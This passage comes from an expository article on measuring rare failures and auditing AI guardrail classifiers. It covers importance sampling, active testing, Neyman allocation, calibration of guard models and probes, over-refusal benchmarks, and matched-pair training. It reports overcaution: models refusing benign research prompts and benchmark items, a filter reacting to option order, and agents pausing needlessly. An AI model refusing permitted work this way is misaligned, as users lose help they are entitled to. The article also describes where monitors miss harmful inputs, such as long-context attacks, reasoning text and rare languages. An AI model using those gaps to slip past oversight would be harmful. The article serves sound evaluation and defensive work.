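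That is roughly 2,100 times faster, but the speedup is only a tenth of the increase in crashes. It was smaller because the crashes had very unequal weights, so a few of them dominated the estimate. If all the weights had been equal, about 9,400 drives would have been enough.

Most of the traffic in these tests still behaves naturally, so crashes in ordinary conditions can occur and be counted. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which over 90% of self-driving cars' crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This doesn't mean ordinary conditions are riskier than unusual ones, since most driving takes place in them, but a test limited to unusual dangers would miss most crashes.

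They therefore combine two tests. The first puts the car through 14 standard scenarios, with more cases at the higher levels of risk. The second estimates the crash rate over whole trips in weighted hostile traffic. In simulation, the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The whole-trip test also showed that the system stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, which its developers then fixed.

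The proportion of edge cases in a set matters less for improving a system than for measuring how often it fails. The University of Michigan (2026) reports that in simulation, near misses are about a thousand times as common as crashes, and that training a driving system on both works better than training it on crashes alone.

### Rare failures of language models

A language model can give a harmless answer to a prompt thousands of times and then a harmful one. To estimate how often that happens, a tester can draw answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, and weight each by how likely the original model was to produce it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) compares this method with ordinary sampling on a benchmark of harmful requests. For most requests, 1,000 importance-weighted answers gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary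 ones.

The altered model needs to make every kind of failure more common. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls it under-coverage when the model doesn't do this, and warns that the estimate can then collapse even though the tester sees more failures than before.

Suppose a model has two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of one in 10,000, so the true failure rate is 0.02%. The altered model gives the first kind once in ten answers and the second once in a million. Among 10,000 samples, the first kind appears about 1,000 times with a weight of 0.001, and contributes the correct 0.01% to the estimate. The second kind has a weight of 100. In about 99 of 100 such tests it doesn't appear, and the tester reports half the true rate. In about one of 100 it appears once, and the estimate is 1.01%, about 50 times the true rate.

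The estimate is technically unbiased, because its average over endless repetitions is correct. But a tester who makes it once will almost certainly get 0.01%, and the roughly 1,000 failures observed will make that figure look reliable.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of building an altered one. They use the model's internal activations to identify unfinished answers that look more likely to end in failure, and periodically shift sampling effort towards them. This improves on plain random sampling in their experiments, but it depends on recognising which unfinished answers are likely to fail.

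### Choosing what to label

Often the inputs already exist and the expensive part is having people judge the results. Active testing means choosing which results to label while keeping the estimate unbiased. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, point out that labelling the items on which a model is least certain will probably overstate its error, since those items are harder than average. Instead, they draw items at random with unequal probabilities and correct for this with weights. If a pool contains N items and the tester will label M of them, the weight of the m-th label is

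v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · [1/((N − m + 1) · q) − 1],

where q is the probability with which the tester drew that item. If all remaining items were equally likely, the weight is 1. With 10,000 items and 100 labels, an item drawn first with twice the average probability has a weight of about 0.5.

Ideally, a tester would draw each item with probability proportional to the model's loss on it. If the tester could do that exactly, a single label would be enough to calculate the average loss. In practice the losses are unknown, so Kossen and colleagues predict them. The model's own uncertainty is a poor predictor because it can understate the loss on confident mistakes by orders of magnitude. For one image classifier trained on little data, choosing items by the model's own uncertainty did worse than random sampling.

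Predictions from separate models work better than the original model's own, because separate models are less likely to share its mistakes. Kossen and colleagues also give every item a minimum chance of selection, so that no weight becomes very large. In their larger image tests, active testing needed a quarter to half as many labels as random sampling.

The savings on language models have been more modest. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used small models to choose test items for larger ones, which typically cut the estimation error by 25% to 50%. The method failed in one case because many of the labels were wrong. Of the 45 items on which the tested model appeared to do worst, 75% were mislabelled. Selecting items for surprising errors also picks out labelling mistakes, which is a serious concern when the policy edge is blurred.

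Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that weighting each item separately did not beat random sampling when models wrote out their answers in full. The smaller model was sometimes confident where the larger one was unsure, and the few such items that were sampled had very large weights. Sorting the items into bands by uncertainty and sampling at random within each band was more reliable and needed 15% to 28% fewer labels.

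Label predictions from a strong model can also reduce the number of labels needed. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) uses such predictions to reduce random variation in the estimate. It does not assume the predictions are correct, so the estimate stays unbiased even if they are poor.

### Dividing an audit between bands

Once items are sorted into bands, the tester has to decide how many labels each band gets. The statistician Jerzy Neyman gave the answer in 1934. For the most precise estimate of the overall average, the number of labels in a band should be proportional to

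(band's share of all items) × (standard deviation of the results within the band).

A band needs very few labels if every result in it is the same. When each verdict is either right or wrong and the error rate is e, the standard deviation is √(e(1 − e)), which is largest at e = 50%.

The table applies the rule to the earlier example of a million requests, with gross errors included, and an audit of 1,000 labels.

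| Band | Share of requests | Error rate | Standard deviation | Labels, equal costs | Labels, far errors 100 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 5% | 31% | 0.462 | 324 | 9 |
| Middle | 15% | 2.4% | 0.153 | 322 | 9 |
| Far | 80% | 0.1% | 0.032 | 354 | 982 |

When all errors are equally serious, each band gets about a third of the labels. The near band's share of the labels is more than six times its share of the traffic, so some concentration is right, but two thirds of the labels still go to the other bands. The estimate of the overall error rate (2.0%) has a standard error of 0.23 percentage points, compared with 0.44 for 1,000 requests picked at random. Random sampling would need about 3,800 labels to be as precise.

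If a far error causes 100 times as much loss, the quantity to estimate is the average loss, and the standard deviation in the far band is also 100 times as large. Nearly all of the audit's checks should then go to the far band, because almost all the uncertainty about the total loss comes from there. This is consistent with the earlier result that, with the same losses per error, the next check prevents more loss near the edge. That result applies to checks that correct the wrong verdicts they find, while an audit is used to measure the total loss.

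Even with the best division, this audit is much too small. At an error rate of 0.1%, an audit with 982 labels finds about one error far from the edge on average, with a 37% chance of finding none. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the average loss would take about 68,000 labels.

Neyman's rule also requires the standard deviations, which the tester doesn't know at the start. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows how badly guessing them can go wrong. It divides the verdicts of an online comment classifier into five equal bands by confidence. The classifier was wrong on 31.2% of the least confident fifth and 2.1% of the most confident fifth. The ideal division of 2,000 labels gave 703 to the least confident fifth.

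A simple method that estimated the standard deviations from a small pilot sample, and updated them as it went, gave that fifth 1,506 labels. Its mean squared error was almost 34 times that of the ideal division. Giving every band the same number of labels led to a mean squared error only 21% higher than the ideal division's.

Small pilots are unreliable because they usually miss rare errors. If a band has an error rate of 2.1%, there is an 81% chance that ten labels from it will show no errors. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the method assigns no more labels to that band. Morikawa and colleagues solve this by drawing a plausible value for each band's standard deviation at every step, so a band with few labels can still get more. Their method came within about 8% of the ideal.

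They also advise setting a minimum number of labels for each band, since the division of labels that best estimates an overall average can neglect a small or seemingly uniform group that matters for safety. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) raises a related problem for developers who use labels to decide on a model update. The prompts with the greatest potential downside can limit how quickly evidence for the update builds up, and Neyman's rule may label those prompts too rarely.

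### When a band shows no failures

A minimum for each band can be based on how high an error rate the developer is willing to leave undetected. If the true error rate in a band is e, the chance that n random labels reveal no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for e gives

e ≈ 3/n.

If n random checks find no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If one check finds a failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

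Even if the 982 labels in the far band reveal no errors, the error rate there could still be 0.31%, or about 2,400 wrong verdicts among the 800,000 far requests. If each does 100 times as much damage as an error nearer the edge, together they could do more than ten times as much damage as all the other errors combined.

Showing that the far band's error rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 random labels from that band with no errors. Tests near the edge cannot replace any of these labels, because the rule applies only to the band the labels came from. Even with no errors found, the band may still contain a small region of failures, though the result limits how much of the band's traffic that region can contain. By the earlier lower bound, no method of choosing labels can reliably find such a region with fewer labels.

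## Do guardrail classifiers err mostly near their own threshold?

A guardrail classifier is usually more likely to be wrong when its score is close to its threshold. But most of its scores are far from the threshold, so a large share of its errors can be too. That share varies by classifier and kind of input.

Researchers usually report a classifier's confidence rather than its margin. If the threshold is 0.5, the margin is the confidence minus 0.5. A score of 0.97 is a verdict of "harmful" with 97% confidence, a score of 0.03 is a verdict of "harmless" with 97% confidence, and both have a margin of 0.47. An error made with more than 90% confidence therefore has a margin of more than 0.4, out of a possible 0.5.

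### Measuring calibration

A checker is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of its verdicts with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of how far a checker falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

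ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of verdicts in bin m and N is the total. The bins normally have equal widths. This invented example uses three unequal ones to keep the table short.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Errors | Errors if perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 45 | 40 |
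| 70–90% | 100 | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 30 | 20 |
| 90–100% | 800 | 98% | 93% | 5 points | 56 | 16 |

The ECE is 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.5%. A verdict in the bottom bin is more than six times as likely to be wrong as one in the top bin, so a reviewer with time for one more check should use it on the bottom bin. But the top bin contains 43% of all the errors, and would still contain 21% with perfect calibration.

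The ECE alone doesn't show where a checker's errors are. It ignores the direction of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so an underconfident checker can have the same ECE as an overconfident one. A checker that is right on 90% of requests and reports 90% confidence on every one has an ECE of zero, but a reviewer can't use its confidence to choose which verdicts to check.

### Nine guards in 2024

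Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guardrail classifiers on twelve benchmarks. They computed each classifier's confidence from the relative probabilities of its two possible answers, such as "safe" and "unsafe". WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%.

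Liu and colleagues also plotted how four of the classifiers distributed their confidence on one set of prompts. Three gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence, and the fourth also tended toward high confidence. If 90% of a classifier's verdicts are that confident, those verdicts account for more than half of its errors whenever their error rate is more than one-ninth that of the remaining verdicts.

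One classifier, Llama-Guard, must have made many of its errors with high confidence. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 9.0% on one benchmark but 68.1% on a set of harmful requests from HarmBench. A harmful request that scores just below 0.5 adds a gap of about 50 points, and a correct verdict adds at most 50. The average could reach 68 only if Llama-Guard scored many harmful requests well below its threshold.

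WildGuard's confidence on adversarial prompts was a poor guide to its accuracy, mostly because it was too low. Its ECE was 34.9%, and its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, was 92.8%. That F1 score means that at most 13.4% of its verdicts were wrong, so errors can account for at most 13.4 points of the ECE. The other 21.5 or more points must come from correct verdicts that WildGuard gave with too little confidence.

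Calibration also depended on which language model had written the text. When WildGuard judged ten models' responses to adversarial prompts, its ECE ranged from 9.2% to 37.3%. Liu and colleagues also asked Llama-Guard 3 to judge responses that consisted of a single space, which is harmless whatever the user had asked. On average, it gave these blank responses a 62.9% probability of being safe after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones. These errors came from judging the prompt instead of the response, so they didn't depend on whether the response was borderline.

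Developers can correct some of this without retraining the classifier. The standard method, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant T. With T = 2, a confidence of 97% becomes 85% and a confidence of 60% becomes 55%. Temperature scaling barely reduced WildGuard's average ECE on prompts, from 14.4% to 14.0%, and raised MD-Judge's on responses from 11.4% to 14.5%. Liu and colleagues had chosen T using a single benchmark, and that value may not have suited the others.

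Even when it works, temperature scaling doesn't help reviewers find errors. It changes no verdict at a threshold of 0.5 and leaves the verdicts in the same order of confidence. A reviewer who starts with the least confident verdicts would check the same items in the same order, so a harmful request near the bottom of the list would stay there.

### Later guards and very confident errors

In September 2026, Lek and colleagues compared 13 guardrail classifiers on seven benchmarks. They plotted each classifier's overconfident error rate, the share of all items it misjudges with more than 90% confidence, against its expected calibration error (ECE). Their own classifier, LLaDA-Guard, was low on both. Qwen3Guard was considerably higher on both, although it was the best at ranking harmful items above harmless ones.

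They also reported two measures that penalise confident errors more than less confident ones. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of harm and the truth (1 or 0), so a single error can score at most 1. The log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the classifier gave the correct answer, and has no upper limit. A wrong verdict has a log loss of 0.9 at 60% confidence, 4.6 at 99% and 9.2 at 99.99%. The table shows six of the classifiers, and lower is better in every column.

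| Classifier | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama-Guard 3 | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Llama-Guard 4 | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian (2B) | 25.8% | 0.207 | 0.63 |

Llama-Guard 4 has an unremarkable ECE and Brier score, but its log loss is far worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving every item a 50% chance of being harmful. It must have made some errors with more than 99.99% confidence, because otherwise its Brier score of 0.127 would have limited its log loss to about 1.2. Checks near the threshold would miss these errors, because their scores are almost at the far end of the scale.

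LLaDA-Guard uses a different method. It hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can restore them, first on the assumption that the text is safe and then on the assumption that it is unsafe. Its score is

log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe).

Every part of the text contributes to this score, so a single alarming phrase has less influence than it does on a classifier trained only to predict the verdict. The method takes more computation because by default it averages three sets of hidden words for each assumption. Lek and colleagues tested mainly on English text and warn that the results don't guarantee robustness to new kinds of input or to attackers who adapt.

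Other errors in the same study were closer to the threshold. Lek and colleagues gave eight classifiers a set of harmless prompts containing words that often appear in attacks on AI systems. The classifiers raised 36 false alarms in total, with an average confidence of about 73%. Granite Guardian raised 20 of these, mostly at 65% to 71% confidence. A reviewer checking the least confident verdicts would probably have found many of them.

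Comparisons between the two studies are unreliable because their figures differ widely even for the same classifier on the same benchmark. Liu and colleagues reported an ECE of 19.8% for WildGuard on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations, while Lek and colleagues reported 8.0%. The fall in the best average from 14.4% to 8.8% is therefore weak evidence that guardrails have improved.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that general-purpose language models were most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones. If guardrails behave the same way, their confidence falls too little on difficult requests, and their errors on those requests lie further from the threshold than they would if the guardrails were well calibrated.

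### When the verdict is right but the model still answers

Some failures look like a checker's errors but occur after the checker has given the correct verdict. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) examines three open models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten languages common on the web, but only 43.9% in six rare ones.

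To find out why, Aziz and colleagues averaged the models' activations on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts in the common languages. They took the difference between the two averages as a direction and used each prompt's position along it as a harmfulness score. In most of the rare languages, this score still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones well, but harmful prompts scored lower than in the common languages, so the threshold for the common languages was too high. When a misplaced threshold is the only problem, the errors lie close to it and a better threshold removes them.

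Aziz and colleagues then built a classifier on scores of this kind, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each rare language to help calibrate it. They strengthened the harmfulness signal inside the model to make it refuse when the classifier labelled a prompt harmful, and removed the signal when the label was harmless. Refusals of harmful prompts in the rare languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%.

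They also measured how far the harmful prompts were from the classifier's threshold. The scales differ between models, so the margins are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Average margin of newly refused prompts | Average margin of prompts still not refused | Share of remaining failures that the classifier had labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.551 | 0.276 | 6.3% |
| Qwen | 0.460 | 0.324 | 67.8% |
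| Llama | 0.394 | 0.319 | 50.3% |

For all three models, the remaining failures were closer to the threshold on average, as the edge argument predicts. For Gemma, the classifier had also missed nearly all of them, so a better threshold could prevent many. For Qwen, the classifier had correctly labelled about two thirds of the prompts as harmful but the model still didn't refuse, so more accurate verdicts near the threshold would not have prevented those failures.

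The difference was even larger on a benchmark in Indonesian and related languages. The classifier missed 5% to 6% of harmful prompts, but Qwen failed to refuse another 28% that the classifier had caught, and Llama another 38%. An automated judge identified the refusals, and a human audit found that it somewhat overcounted them. A separate guardrail that blocks whatever it flags would avoid the failures to refuse. A system that only nudges the model towards refusing needs tests of what the model does after a correct verdict, even when the classifier's score is far from its threshold.

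### Errors that depend on the format

The kind of input can matter more than how close a request is to the policy edge. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations of the language model it protects. It takes little extra computation because the model produces those activations anyway. The table compares a standard design, called an attention probe, with the probe they selected for further experiments.

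| Kind of input | Error | Selected probe | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Benign security prompts that resemble attacks | False alarm | 6.7% | 10.1% |
| Ordinary coding requests in very long contexts | False alarm | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Short attacks | Miss | 8.6% | 10.0% |
| Attacks in very long contexts | Miss | 3.0% | 87.9% |
| Attacks over several turns | Miss | 26.3% | 35.9% |

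The first two rows fit the edge argument. The selected probe raised false alarms almost ten times as often on benign security prompts, which are close to the policy edge, as on ordinary ones. Part of this difference was deliberate, because Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times the weight of one on a benign security prompt when they set the threshold.

Despite these rates, most false alarms in real use could be on ordinary requests rather than security prompts. If 1% of benign traffic resembled an attack, about nine in ten false alarms on short prompts would be on ordinary requests. The two groups would produce equal numbers of false alarms only if about 9% of benign traffic resembled an attack.

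The attention probe failed in a different way on attacks, missing 10% of short ones but 88% of those in very long contexts. The long inputs contained harmful requests surrounded by large amounts of program code. The code did not make the requests any more acceptable, so a tester who looked only for requests near the policy edge would have had no reason to try these inputs. Kramár and colleagues report error rates rather than margins, so we don't know how close the misses were to the probe's threshold. But the probe averages over the whole input, so its scores for these attacks were plausibly close to those for harmless code.

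The selected probe avoids most of this problem by taking the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. Training the attention probe on long inputs also worked, cutting its misses on long attacks to 1.3%, but raised the cost of training 22-fold. Another design caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of ordinary long requests, which would make it useless in practice.

No method was best on every kind of input, and some of the samples seem to be small. For example, every error rate for benign multi-turn conversations is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that there were only 61 of them. Kramár and colleagues also used a probe as the first stage of a cascade, but a cascade can't correct the probe's confident errors.

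Guardrails have similar trouble with the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, August 2026), a benchmark, tested 18 guardrail classifiers on prompts, reasoning and final responses. The average F1 score was 75.8% on prompts, 70.5% on final responses and 66.3% on reasoning. WildGuard's score fell from 86.4% on prompts to 59.6% on reasoning, while that of YuFeng-XGuard, the best classifier on reasoning, fell only from 88.3% to 84.3%.

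The F1 score probably dropped by 27 points because developers had trained most of these classifiers on prompts and final responses, so reasoning was a new kind of input for them. Two features of the test also call for some caution, though neither is likely to explain a drop that large. Three language models supplied most of the correct labels by majority vote, and unsafe items were less common among the reasoning texts than among the prompts, which by itself lowers F1 slightly.

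### Looking for unknown unknowns

An unknown unknown is an item on which a model is confident but wrong. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) contrasts these with known unknowns and says that active learning can't discover them. The earlier example of uncertainty sampling shows why. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes the same problem in systems that refer doubtful cases to people, where nobody checks a photo if the model is certain that it shows a cat.

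*Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) gives an example of how such errors arise. A classifier trained only on photos of light-furred cats and dark-furred dogs confidently labels a light-furred dog as a cat. Fur colour distinguished cats from dogs perfectly in the training photos, so those photos could not have revealed the mistake.

The simplest way to find confident errors is to audit a random sample of confident verdicts. The classifier in the three-bin example was wrong on 7% of its most confident verdicts, so 100 random checks in the top bin would find about seven errors. Rarer errors require much larger audits, as the rule of three implies.

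Even a well-calibrated checker makes some confident errors, so an auditor also needs to know how many to expect. *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (2021) uses a ratio for this:

standardised discovery ratio = errors found / Σ (1 − confidence),

where the sum runs over all the checked items. If an auditor checks 200 random verdicts with an average confidence of 98%, the expected number of errors is four. Five errors give a ratio of 1.25, which could easily be chance. Fourteen give a ratio of 3.5, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 audits if the confidence were accurate.

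An auditor can also use the results of earlier checks to decide where to look next. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* proposes a bandit algorithm for this, which favours places where it has found errors but still checks others. The paper assumes that confident errors come from systematic gaps in the training data, so they should occur in groups. If they do, the algorithm finds more errors per check than random sampling. As with other targeted tests, the raw results don't give the overall error rate.

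Random audits of real traffic are also limited to what users have already sent. If one request in 100,000 is an attack in a very long context, an audit of 10,000 requests has about a 90% chance of including none. A developer who deliberately tests 20 such attacks on the attention probe would expect it to miss 17 or 18 of them. Testing each new language, length and type of text separately is therefore a way to find large failures with few tests, but it only covers types that someone has thought of.

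Developers can recruit other people to look for failures they haven't thought of themselves. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost challenged workers to find a model's unknown unknowns, with larger rewards for worse failures. A flat payment for any error would encourage people to submit borderline items, which are the easiest errors to find and the hardest to judge.

*Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 public challenge that gave participants an incentive to find photos that image classifiers mislabelled. The approach in *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives people more guidance by approximating a model's confident predictions with simple rules and asking workers to contradict them. If the rule is that animals with light fur are cats, a worker can respond with a photo of a white dog.

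The number of errors people find this way depends on how many people take part and how hard they try, so it is a poor measure of how often the checker fails. A developer can still learn from one well-chosen example which kind of input to sample next.

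## How do guardrails fare on borderline requests, where people may disagree?

Developers can reduce a guardrail's errors on borderline requests by training it on examples from both sides of the edge of what the policy allows. Some errors remain because people disagree about where that edge is, and neither training nor checking can remove these errors.

### Pairs of nearly identical requests

Suppose a chatbot may help people write honest reviews but not fake ones. These two requests form a matched pair:

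- Write a one-star review of the café where I had cold soup yesterday.
- Write a one-star review of the café that opened across from mine yesterday.

A guard that blocks every request for a one-star review is right about one request in each pair like this, so it scores 50%. The same rule would score 90% on data where 90% of fake-review requests ask for one star and only 10% of honest ones do. Tests on matched pairs expose such shortcuts, and training on pairs discourages them.

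The idea is older than today's guardrails. As *HaloGuard 1.0* recounts, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton revised documents in 2020 just enough to reverse the correct label. Classifiers trained on only the original or only the revised documents failed on the other set. In the same year, Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, which consist of test items edited slightly to change their labels, to check whether a classifier's boundary is in the right place around each original item.

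Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built pairs on a much larger scale, with up to a million examples for each of six tasks. For harmful requests, they had the language model Claude rewrite each request as a real person might type it, along with a harmless version that kept as many of its words as possible. For example, a request for a printer that makes passable twenty-pound notes becomes harmless if the notes are stage money. They also tracked words such as "never" that kept turning up on one side of the pairs, and had later pairs use them on the other side to keep a classifier from learning the word instead of the difference in intent.

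Another of their datasets pairs the same text with two different rules, one that it breaks and one that it doesn't. Each example shows the text with one of the rules. The classifier has to apply that particular rule, so a general sense of what is harmful doesn't help.

Wu and Wei made their own data partly because many public safety datasets were too easy. On some of them, a probe came close to a perfect score after only 32 labels. On those they could check, a classifier that ignored word order could predict the labels. A high score on such a dataset is little evidence that a guard can tell apart two requests with nearly the same words.

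### Harmless requests that look harmful

The benchmarks XSTest and OR-Bench test whether a system refuses safe requests that look unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. OR-Bench's prompts are computer-generated, which allows a much larger test. Recent models do well on tests like these. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that the language model Qwen3-8B, tested without further training, refused only 2% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts.

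In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 5,914 harmless prompts from over-refusal benchmarks. The models hardly ever refused prompts from the classic benchmarks. Jordan also repeated the prompts that each model had refused, apart from the clearly harmful ones. Each model was inconsistent on between 9 and 144 prompts, refusing on some attempts and answering on others, so the boundary between what these models answer and what they refuse is also blurred.

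Models still refuse specialists' requests far more often. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a benchmark of biological research prompts, three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests. GPT-5.5 refused more of these benign prompts (57.9%) than of the borderline ones (51.9%), and changing its refusal threshold would not fix that ordering.

Refusals also interfere with tests that aren't about safety. *GlobeBench* (2026) measures how well models simulate text-based environments. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41% of its items and Claude Fable 5 refused 80%. Of all refusals, 99.4% came with a notice about forbidden cybersecurity content. Some items may have contained such content, so these figures are not false-alarm rates.

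A clearer mistake appears in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), where models chose between a certain outcome and a gamble. On one task, Claude Opus 5.5's safety filter refused 89% of requests that presented the gamble first and 1% of those that presented the certain outcome first. The order of the options can't make a request harmful, so the filter must have been reacting to the wording. Tests like this, where a small change shouldn't affect the verdict, complement matched pairs, where a small change should reverse it.

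AI agents also err towards caution. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether models go ahead with actions near the edge of what they may do. The models held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead, and went ahead in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. The benchmark has roughly equal numbers of both kinds of case, so nearly all the errors were unnecessary pauses. Erring this way makes sense if a wrong action does far more damage than an unnecessary pause.

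### What training near the edge achieves

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes training data built around the edge of what its policy allows. For each kind of harmful request, the written policy lists the vocabulary it shares with legitimate requests and the legitimate uses most likely to cause confusion. Under arson, for example, the shared vocabulary includes "accelerant" and "pour pattern", and the legitimate uses include analysing a fire investigator's report. A language model then writes matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, with the harmless request taking one of nine legitimate angles, such as law, history or journalism.

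The developers always put the harmful and harmless halves of a pair, and all their translations, in the same part of the data. If the guard trained on the harmful half and was tested on the harmless one, the result could reflect familiarity with the topic. The developers also apply disguises such as role-play or unusual formatting to both halves, so that the disguise gives no clue to the correct verdict.

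This edge-centred dataset consists of 35% harmful requests, 48% harmless requests close to a particular edge, and 17% harmless requests that don't belong to any particular edge. The developers included the last group because a guard can also raise false alarms on everyday requests, and examples from near the edge don't correct that.

The smaller of the two HaloGuard models averaged an F1 score of 90.9% on seven benchmarks, compared with 87.0% for the best of the other open guards. It wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The developers report no version trained without the pairs, and the model also differed from the other guards in its base model, its policy and the rest of its data, so it is unclear how much the pairs contributed.

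Some of HaloGuard's advantage might come from familiarity with the benchmarks. Its largest leads were on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, and its developers had modeled their own prompts on examples from the training portions of both datasets. Familiarity probably doesn't explain all of the advantage, since *GLiGuard* trained on WildGuard's training data and scored 87.5% on WildGuardTest, while HaloGuard scored 95.9%. The figures for the larger HaloGuard model need more caution, because its miss rate is 7.7% in one table and 9.6% in another.

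López-Ávila and colleagues isolated the effect of near-edge training data. They wanted a model to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer other political questions, such as factual ones about the same election. They used a generator to turn harmful political requests into harmless ones on the same topic. They then compared training with and without 4,986 of these harmless requests, and tested the resulting models on 1,539 new pairs.

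| | Without the harmless counterparts | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 1,414 (91.9%) | 1,350 (87.7%) |
| Harmless requests refused | 507 (32.9%) | 64 (4.2%) |

The additional data prevented 443 false alarms and caused 64 more misses. If harmful and harmless requests are equally common, this is worthwhile as long as a miss is less than about seven times as bad as a false alarm. If there are ten harmless requests for every harmful one, that limit rises to about 70 times.

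The model also became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If the original model's scores for the two groups were normally distributed with equal spread, raising its threshold until it refused only 4.2% of harmless requests would have cut its refusals of harmful ones to about 54%, compared with 87.7% after the additional data was used.

### Do the gains carry over?

The new pairs came from the same generator as the training data and covered the same topic, so they only test whether the training carries over to similar requests. López-Ávila and colleagues suggest that the harmless counterparts mainly help on requests similar to the pairs. They used other data to reduce refusals on XSTest, whose prompts are mostly not about politics. In one comparison, they replaced a different model's answers to harmless requests with answers that Qwen3-8B had written itself and a guard model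 had checked. Refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, while unsafe answers on general benchmarks rose modestly.

Refusals spread much further. In another run, López-Ávila and colleagues trained the model only to refuse harmful political requests. Its unsafe answers on three general benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but it refused 185 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, up from 5. The training had moved the behaviour edge for requests unrelated to politics, which a test on political requests alone would not have revealed. The evidence comes mostly from one model, and the datasets they compared sometimes differed in other ways too.

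Guardrails can also fail to transfer between languages. An early version of HaloGuard was trained on translations of harmful requests but not of harmless ones. It learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The developers then translated both the harmful and the harmless request in each pair, as *HaloGuard 1.0* describes. This reduced the problem, but results still varied enormously between languages.

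| Language group | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| European languages and Hebrew | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Southeast Asian languages | 62.7% | 8.7% |
| Indic languages | 68.5% | 5.8% |

The developers attribute the high rates in the last two groups partly to the small share of harmful requests in their training data, 30.1% for Southeast Asian languages and 28.7% for Indic ones. Their figures don't support this, because the share was even smaller for the European group (26.7%) and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%). Training on pairs in a language did not guarantee that the guard would separate harmful from harmless requests well in that language. A developer who has trained a guard on pairs still needs to test it on every kind of ordinary request it will receive.

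### When the label may be wrong

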